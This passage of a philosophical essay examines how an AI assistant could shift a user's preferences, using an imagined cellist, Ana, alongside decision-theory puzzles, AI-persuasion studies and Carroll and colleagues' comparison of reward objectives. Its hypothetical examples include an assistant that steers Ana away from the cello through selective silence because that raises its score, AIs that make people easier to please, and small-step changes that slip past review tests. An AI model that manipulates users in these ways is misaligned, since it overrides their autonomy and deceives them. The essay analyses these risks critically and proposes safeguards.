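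Even goods that last may go unused. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Fine wine normally improves for some years and then goes bad. Pollock imagines a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which improves for ever, and asks when to drink it.

Suppose the owner is immortal, and the wine is worth nothing when new but gains one point of quality a year. Each year, she would do better to wait another year. But if she always waits, she never opens the bottle and gets nothing, which is worse than opening it after one year. The same happens if the quality rises towards 10 without ever getting there, reaching 9 after nine years and 9.9 after ninety-nine, because the wine would still be better the next year.

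Ana didn't use her ticket because the assistant scored her for holding it. The owner of the wine cares only about drinking it, but she never does, because the wine would always be slightly better if she waited. So even an assistant that knew exactly what Ana enjoyed could put off her return to the cello for ever, if each extra year of overtime would make the return slightly better.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses a group of related puzzles. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. For each piece, she does better to eat it, whatever she decides about the others. If she follows this reasoning for every piece, she eats them all and God expels her.

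Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that there is no best number of pieces. If Eve can bind herself, she should commit to some large finite number. A plan to stop at a million won't help if she is free to revise it, because after the millionth piece she will have just as good a reason to take one more. They accept that if she can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't affect later ones, it is rational for her to take every piece. In their view, she is ruined because she can't commit, rather than because of faulty reasoning.

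Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, thinks this excuses standard decision theory too easily, and argues that the same excuse would have surprising implications in other debates. But both sides agree that a planner that can't commit itself may reach a disastrous result through steps that each look sensible. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which each choice in a series is better than the last but the choice the series converges on is much worse. This risk is reason enough to build a way of stopping into an assistant.

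### What brings the waiting to an end

Death is one thing that ends the waiting. If the owner of the wine knew which year would be her last, she would drink it by then. If instead she had a 2 per cent chance of dying each year, and the wine gained a point a year without limit, her best plan would be to open it in year 49 or 50, but she would have only about a 37 per cent chance of living that long. If medicine halved the yearly risk, the best time would be year 99 or 100, and her chance of living until then would still be about 37 per cent. A longer life may not make Ana more likely to return to the cello, because it can make waiting longer worthwhile.

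Discounting may end the waiting too, but only if the discount rate is high enough. Suppose each year of waiting makes Ana's return to the cello 5 per cent better, and she has a 2 per cent chance of dying in that year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, waiting a year multiplies the value of the return by

1.05 × 0.98 / 1.05 = 0.98

so she should start now. At a rate of 1 per cent, it multiplies the value by

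1.05 × 0.98 / 1.01 ≈ 1.02

so she should wait, and next year the same calculation will tell her to wait again. She would stop waiting only when her yearly risk of dying rose to almost 4 per cent, which for many people happens at around eighty. In this example, the change of discount rate that Cannell treats as minor is enough to postpone the cello from today until old age.

A spending rule works even for someone who is patient and immortal. Ana could tell the assistant to set aside money for lessons and to keep two evenings a week free once she turns fifty. She can't show that fifty is the best age, since fifty-one might look slightly better, but any date is better than never. But the rule has to bind the assistant. When she turns fifty, the case for waiting one more year will be as strong as it was at forty-nine, and an assistant free to reconsider may argue for it persuasively.

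### How quickly persuasion wears off

If an assistant has talked Ana out of something, the effect may fade. Researchers have measured how long AI persuasion lasts, but mostly for opinions and beliefs rather than what people want.

Effects on political opinions fade considerably. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the UK spent an average of nine minutes discussing a political issue with a language model that researchers had instructed to change their minds. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers asked 2,782 people for their views again after 5 to 10 months. About 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the human persuaders' effect, which was too little to detect reliably. In a separate experiment on charitable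 giving, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Changes in belief may last longer when the AI gives people evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a language model talked with people who believed a conspiracy theory and used evidence to answer their reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later.

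According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper behind that result because the researchers had not consistently applied their rules for excluding participants. The researchers said that a reanalysis supported their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers, with the same main results. The two-month follow-up covered only the first of their two studies, which had 748 participants after screening.

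Two other experiments studied something closer to a person's values, but followed people for only two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot tried to shift the moral judgments of about 50 people. On the researchers' index of persuasion, its effect rose from 0.087 immediately afterwards to 0.158 two weeks later. But the index also rose for a neutral chatbot, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two hardly changed. This is some evidence that the shift lasted, but not that it grew. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), talking with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, a change many people would welcome. Among 400 participants, the effect was as large after 14 days as at first.

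Most of these experiments tested a single session, but Ana's assistant talks to her every day. If 40 per cent of an effect survived each month and the assistant repeated the conversation monthly, the total would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. If it then stopped, less than a fifth would remain after two months. Recovery would then be easy, but it is probably too optimistic to assume such steady fading. At that rate almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet 14 per cent remained in the longer study. The two studies differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that part of the effect fades quickly and the rest may last.

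### Habits and skills after a break

Experiments with social media show that people can partly undo a habit if something interrupts it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Participants spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, and they reported slightly higher well-being. In the weeks after the experiment, they used Facebook roughly a fifth less than the comparison group.

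In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) also found lasting effects from temporarily paying people to use social media less. Giving people a tool to limit their own future screen time reduced their use substantially. In the paper's model, self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use, which suggests that many people would welcome help returning to habits they prefer.

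These results are both encouraging and worrying for Ana. A month without the assistant might weaken her new habit of working late. But if a month's break can weaken the habit of using Facebook, it might also weaken the habit of playing the cello, so an assistant that filled four Tuesdays in a row could do lasting damage without persuading her of anything.

There is less evidence about whether people can recover lost skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards.

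The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study compared two periods without randomisation, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of it. It also didn't test whether the doctors would regain their skill after working without AI for a while. Ana's case is different because the assistant doesn't play the cello for her. She would lose her skill through lack of practice. People often relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, so she has a fair chance of getting some of it back, though perhaps not enough to play in a quartet.

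### Keeping a way back

The easiest safeguard may be for Ana never to stop playing completely. If she played one evening a month, she would keep some of her skill and be reminded regularly of what she likes about playing. In the example with invented probabilities, suppose this raised the chance that she could still play from 0.6 to 0.9, and the chance that she still wanted to from 0.1 to 0.6. Her chance of playing at sixty would then rise from 5 to 46 per cent.

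Protected time can also contribute to lock-in, a state in which someone's preferences no longer change even for good reasons. If the evening were reserved for cello for twenty-five years, Ana might keep playing out of duty when she would rather have taken up painting. She could reduce this risk by reserving the evening without specifying the activity, and by having the arrangement expire every few years unless she renewed it. But the assistant could then end the protection just by keeping her from renewing it.

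Regular reviews could catch changes that protected time did not prevent. At 35, Ana could record herself playing the cello and explaining why she likes it, then watch the recording every year. Someone other than the assistant would have to keep it, because an assistant with an incentive to influence her might edit it or choose a bad moment to show it. Ideally, the assistant would also avoid discussing the cello for a month before each review. If persuasion about the cello faded as political persuasion does, more than half the effect of a recent conversation would be gone by then. The pause would help less with changes that fade slowly.

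A review becomes risky if the earlier record always overrides the person's current view. Carroll and colleagues show this with an AI whose objective is to satisfy a person's initial standards forever. The AI leaves Bob alone if he dislikes conspiracy theories at the start, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, its best plan is to keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Freezing someone's standards therefore protects whatever they are at the time, including the results of earlier manipulation. The recording is safer as a reminder that Ana can overrule, although this leaves open how much her later contentment should count.

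A commitment made in advance gives stronger protection, and its risks depend on whom it binds. The rule that frees Ana's evenings once she turns fifty binds only the assistant. If she had a new child or a sick parent by then, she could use the evenings differently. A rule like Alice's about unhealthy food, under which the assistant must refuse later requests, would bind Ana herself. It may save her from a passing temptation, but it would also stop her from acting on something she had learned since.

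One compromise is a waiting period. Ana could change the rule at any time, but the change would take effect only after three months, and the assistant could not discuss it with her in the meantime. She could require a similar delay before the assistant sold her cello or gave up her place in an orchestra, since those decisions are hard to reverse. The delay would be a nuisance when she had good reasons for a change, but it would never hold her back for more than three months.

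These safeguards work best for things that will still be available later. If Ana reviewed her life only every five years, her daughter could have started school before the first review. For goods available only at a particular time, she would need to protect the hours in advance or hold reviews often enough to act while some of that time remained.

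## Which self may judge the change

Suppose Ana stops playing the cello at 35, watches her old recording at 60 and feels no wish to play again. The younger Ana would have called this a loss, but the older one is content and thinks her younger self made too much of a hobby. Neither has the facts wrong, so more information would not settle the matter, and whoever designs the assistant has to decide whose judgment counts.

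### When no plan suits every self

In the dynamic-reward model, each of a person's possible states of mind, θ, has its own reward function, R_θ. To find out what one of these selves would choose, score a whole course of events by that self's standard, including the steps at which the person holds a different one:

EU_θ(π) = E[Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})], summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Here E is the average over what might happen if the AI follows policy π. The policy with the highest score is the best one by that self's standard. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every self the person could become.

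Much of what Ana's assistant does is not ambiguous, since every version of Ana wants it to pay her rent on time. The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories is ambiguous because his original self and his conspiracy theorist self disagree. Over ten steps, the original Bob gives 100 points to an AI that always leaves him alone and −1,000 to one that always shows him conspiracy theories. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives the first AI −1,000 and the second 1,000.

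Carroll and his co-authors compare eight objectives that an AI could follow in such cases, and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose standard scores each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at that step | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Any change counts as a success if the last self approves |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | The AI may prevent good changes or make later selves miserable |
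| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have become without the AI | The AI can't help the person improve on that course, and may still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at that step, but the AI may not alter how the person develops | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one step ahead | The AI is less useful and may still choose clickbait |
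| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | The designer may pick badly, and the AI may still change the person |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible self, each with a veto | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

Final reward has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight. But it gives an AI a reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if the AI can act only once, because Bob scores the result after he has changed and gives it 100 points instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, where people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

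An AI that maximises a person's initial reward can become obstructive. In the soup-making game, a robot serving someone who enjoys only carrying plates would stop that person from delivering an onion, even when the onion would help the team, because they might come to enjoy delivering onions and then carry fewer plates. For the same reason, an assistant that served Ana's existing love of the cello might keep her away from a painting class.

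### The reluctant poet

An AI can have a reason to create new wants in a person even if it gets no credit for satisfying them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

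An assistant that scored every step by Derek's original standard would push him into poetry and keep him there. This would change what he wants, because becoming a poet would end his ambition to be one. As a poet he would rate each further step at −10, but the assistant would ignore those ratings, and its best plan would be the same even if they were far worse. Scoring by the standards he would have developed without the AI gives the same result, since he would have gone on dreaming of poetry. An assistant that maximised real-time reward would leave him alone, though that objective has its own faults.

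Ana's hope of joining a quartet could end the same way. Getting good enough might take so much practice that she came to hate the cello, and an assistant that followed her wishes at 35 would still keep her practising.

Some people would still want the assistant to help Derek. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, is convinced by Parfit's argument that wanting to achieve something can be as rational as caring about one's own interests, even if the achievement makes one's life worse. Derek may simply care more about poems than about his mood. Carroll and colleagues class the outcome as undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. Parfit's argument gives a good reason to help Derek start, but a much weaker reason to hold him to poetry for years after he has stopped wanting it.

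### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and his co-authors' own proposal tries to avoid choosing between selves. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach

This means no self would prefer the AI to have done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. The rule doesn't require a common scale for how strongly different selves feel.

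The rule does allow some influence. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, so no plan is best for every version of Taylor. But both future selves and the undecided Taylor agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career.

Such agreement is often missing. For both Bob and Derek, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when an AI has no unambiguously good actions available, its developers should consider whether to build it at all.

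The rule could become stricter as AI gets better at influencing people, because every self the AI could bring about has a veto, even the selves it never would bring about. If the assistant could turn Ana into someone who thought music was a waste of time, that hypothetical Ana would object to a cello lesson, so the assistant could not book one. A designer could exclude the selves that only manipulation would produce, but would first have to know which changes count as manipulation.

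### Being glad afterwards

Governments face a similar problem when they "nudge" people, which means steering their choices without removing any options. Listing healthy food first on a menu is one example. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge afterwards that it had made them better off, once they had the relevant evidence and had corrected any errors in their thinking.

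In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) takes up an objection that Sunstein himself later raised with the philosopher L. A. Paul, that the nudge may have changed the values of the person who judges it. Pettigrew imagines that he prefers to remain child-free but knows that if he adopted a child, he would love the child so much that his preference would reverse. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad afterwards. He still thinks the nudge would be illegitimate, because it would serve an end he did not have when he was nudged.

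Being glad afterwards is a poor guide even when no government is involved. In another of his examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love the child she has and would not exchange it for any other, but that future gladness is a bad reason not to wait.

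Paul calls an experience "personally transformative" if it changes someone's values. On her view, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a choice that changes the self has no rational basis, because the values a person would use to decide are among the things the choice could change. If she is right, the assistant can't work out the rational answer for Ana either, however well it predicts what each Ana would think, and that counts against letting it decide for her.

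An obvious fix is to ask the person both before and after the change. Ana at 35 would object to losing the cello, so the change would fail this test. Pettigrew argues that even this test gives wrong answers in some cases. An assistant could also get around it, or a yearly identity test, by making the change in small steps. If it cut Ana's cello evenings by one a month, she might accept every step and still have stopped playing within nine months.

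The test also depends on what counts as an error. Pettigrew describes someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but declines because he cares much less about his life in retirement. If such steep discounting is irrational, a corrected version of him would welcome a nudge towards £200, but if it only reflects how much he cares, he might not. Experts on rational choice disagree about whether it is irrational, so we can't use the test to settle whether an assistant may make Ana more patient.

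### Choosing on behalf of several selves

According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Krister Bykvist thinks people should consider each person they could become and how that person would judge their own life. Suppose Ana would rate her life 6 out of 10 if she kept hoping for the quartet and 9 if she became content to play at home. On Bykvist's approach, becoming content is the better option. Carroll and colleagues object that it is unwise to trust a future self's judgment if an AI has shaped it.

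Pettigrew also gives weight to past and present selves. He wrote a book on the subject after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child (*Choosing for Changing Selves I*). In LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, he compares his present self to the head of a university department, a job that the members take in turn. The head may favour her own projects a little but must also respect everyone else's. To choose, the present self adds up the scores that all the selves give each option, with a weight for each self.

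Suppose the younger Ana gives 9 to a life with the cello and 3 to a life without it, while the older Ana gives them 4 and 8. If the younger Ana has weight w and the older one has 1 − w, the totals are:

with the cello: 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

without it: 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

The cello scores higher if w, the weight on the self who loves it, is above 0.4. If the weights depended on how long each self lasted, ten years of loving the cello and 25 years of indifference would make w about 0.29, and the cello would score lower. But the indifferent self gets the larger weight only because the assistant changed Ana at 35. An AI that can create selves who approve of its work could use this kind of weighting to justify any change it makes.

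Pettigrew's approach is more convincing for choices people make for themselves, which are the ones he had in mind. Carroll and colleagues note that it is unclear how to set the weights for a series of decisions, and that setting them afresh each time could lead to inconsistent plans. For an assistant, the weights would also have to depend on how each self came about.

### Reasons that lapse

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) rejects the idea that a rational person must give equal weight to what she wants at every time in her life. Under the theory that people should always do what is best for themselves, Ana may put herself before other people but may not put the present before other times. Parfit thinks this combination is hard to defend, because someone deciding what to do asks "What shall I do now?", and "now" works much like "I". If a reason can apply to Ana and not to her neighbour,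 it can also apply to Ana today and not in 25 years.

On the rival theory he discusses, what Ana has most reason to do depends on her aims when she acts. At 35 she has a reason to resist losing the cello. At 60 she no longer has the aim behind that reason, so having once wanted to play gives her no reason to start again.

In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's case for being indifferent to desires one no longer has. People do sometimes honour old aims. For example, someone who has stopped caring about a degree may still finish it because they worked so hard for it. But a defender of Parfit could say that such people now want to finish what they started. Even if Parfit is right, his theory concerns what Ana has reason to do, and it doesn't permit an assistant to remove her reasons by changing her aims.

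### Wants that adapt to poor options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines adaptive preferences, which are wants that adjust, without the person intending it, to what is available. On this view, Ana's contentment is suspect if she stopped wanting to join a quartet only because the assistant had filled the evenings when quartets rehearse.

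The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has a related worry about women who don't complain about having had little education or freedom because they have never expected more. She would judge how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be, and her list of central abilities includes play. This standard does not depend on which Ana the assistant asks. If Ana has no free evenings and can no longer play, she has lost something even if she is content. But the standard protects play in general, so if Ana had swapped the cello for tennis, she might have lost nothing by this standard.

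Adapting isn't always a defect. A fifty-year-old who stops hoping to become a professional footballer is probably better off. Offering the option again is one way to tell resignation from a real change of heart. If a quartet offered Ana a place and she accepted at once, she had only resigned herself to going without it. This test is less useful if the assistant persuaded her to stop wanting the place, because she might then refuse it as sincerely as if she had outgrown the cello by herself.

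### How the change came about

The scores can't distinguish nudging Diana off the sofa from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but how each change happens might. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) starts from the claim that people's values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that only some changes are legitimate, and argues that AI should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

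Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley starts with no opinion of jazz, and a recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about it. Ammann thinks the important difference is how much each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel's change is legitimate on this account, Elsa's is not, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

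This explains more of the common reactions than any rule about which self comes first. It also lets Ana outgrow the cello without letting the assistant change her however it likes. But Ammann offers it as a starting point, and it has gaps. One commenter imagined a pill that pays a million dollars and makes the taker 1 per cent more like a murderer. Each pill makes the next more tempting, so someone could freely choose every step towards becoming a person they would have dreaded, and being able to stop wouldn't protect them once they no longer wanted to.

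### An injury and a considered wish

Cannell appeals to a person's earlier self to defend an AI that would never want a person to die. He imagines a happy man named Bob who develops a small tumour after a cosmic ray strikes his brain, and the tumour makes him want to die. Cannell argues that Bob before the accident would have wanted an AI to intervene, and that the earlier Bob's desire to live outweighs the injured Bob's desire to die.

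Most people would agree that the AI should help Bob. But the example doesn't show that earlier selves should generally prevail, because Cannell thinks the injured Bob would probably accept a treatment that removed the tumour's effects. If so, Bob would want the treatment both before and after the tumour changed him, whereas Ana at sixty might turn down an offer to restore her love of the cello. The causes also differ, since a tumour gives Bob no reasons he could examine and reject. Bob's death would also be irreversible, which is a strong argument for delay whichever self is right.

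A closer comparison would be a tumour that made Bob indifferent to music but perfectly content, so that he refused an operation. Some people would still side with the earlier Bob, because a tumour is no reason to stop loving music. They would then have to explain how the assistant's persuasion differs from a tumour. The difference is large if the assistant gave Ana good reasons, and much smaller if it relied on repetition and good timing. Cannell treats a change in someone's discount rate as minor, but by his own argument about Bob, the wishes Ana had before the assistant made her more patient should outweigh her later ones.

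Cannell also argues that an AI could satisfy every possible version of Bob by bringing about more of the happy ones and fewer of the suicidal ones, since the suicidal ones would rather not exist. This argument doesn't apply to Ana, because the Ana who hopes to join a quartet wants to go on living and playing. Replacing her with a contented Ana would not give her what she wants.

Some wishes to die are unlike the injured Bob's. Another commenter considered euthanasia the right choice in certain situations and pointed out that several countries have legalised it. Someone with a terminal illness may have thought about dying for years and discussed it with family and doctors, and may still want to die after treatment for pain and depression. Her healthy self of ten years ago knew nothing of what she now faces, so it would be strange to let that earlier self decide.

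Cannell's point that most such people would prefer relief from suffering is a good reason to offer every possible treatment first, but it doesn't help someone for whom treatment has failed. Her wish has authority because she has thought it through and still holds it after attempts to help her. The injured Bob's wish also came late, but it has neither of these advantages.

### A slow change that Ana endorses

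Most changes in what people want have less obvious causes than a tumour. Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that they can be gradual or sudden, and can come from outside or from within. Suppose that over three years the assistant never lies to Ana, but it gives her accurate figures about her pension, praises her when she works late and rarely mentions the cello. By 38 she has stopped playing, is glad she stopped and wouldn't go back. At 35 she would have refused this if she had known how it would end.

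| View | Verdict on the change |
|---|---|
| Her standards at the start decide | A loss, since Ana at 35 would have refused |
| Her standards at the end decide | A success, since Ana at 38 is glad |
| Ask her before and after, or give every self a veto | Not allowed, since Ana at 35 objects |
| Parfit | She had a reason to resist at 35 and has none to go back at 38 |
| Paul | Her values give no rational basis for choosing between the two lives |
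| Bykvist | It depends on how each Ana would rate the life she was living |
| Pettigrew | It depends on how much weight each Ana gets |
| Elster | Suspect if she stopped caring only because her evenings had filled up |
| Nussbaum | A loss if she no longer has a real opportunity to play |
| Ammann | Doubtful, since she didn't know where the process was leading and so had little chance to redirect it |

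The change is clearly acceptable only by Ana's final standards, which the assistant helped to create. Her approval at 38 still deserves some weight, since it is her life and overruling her would mean pushing her back towards a hobby she no longer enjoys. But her approval is weak evidence that the assistant was right to change her, because she might have approved just as warmly of the opposite change.

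Pettigrew suggests that people who want to direct their own lives face a more searching question, which is whether they are glad about how they were led to change. Ana may be glad that she stopped playing but not that the assistant led her to stop. If she learned at 38 that it had avoided mentioning the cello because silence raised its score, she might feel manipulated without wanting to play again.

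The assistant could avoid much of this trouble by telling Ana its forecast when she is 35. It could say that people who follow this savings plan usually lose interest in their hobbies within a few years, and ask whether she still wants the plan. If she agreed, both the younger and the older Ana would have consented to the change, and she would know what to watch for. If she refused, the assistant could look for a plan that kept her Tuesdays free. The forecast might itself influence her, especially if the assistant put it in a flattering way, but she would at least decide while she still loved the cello.
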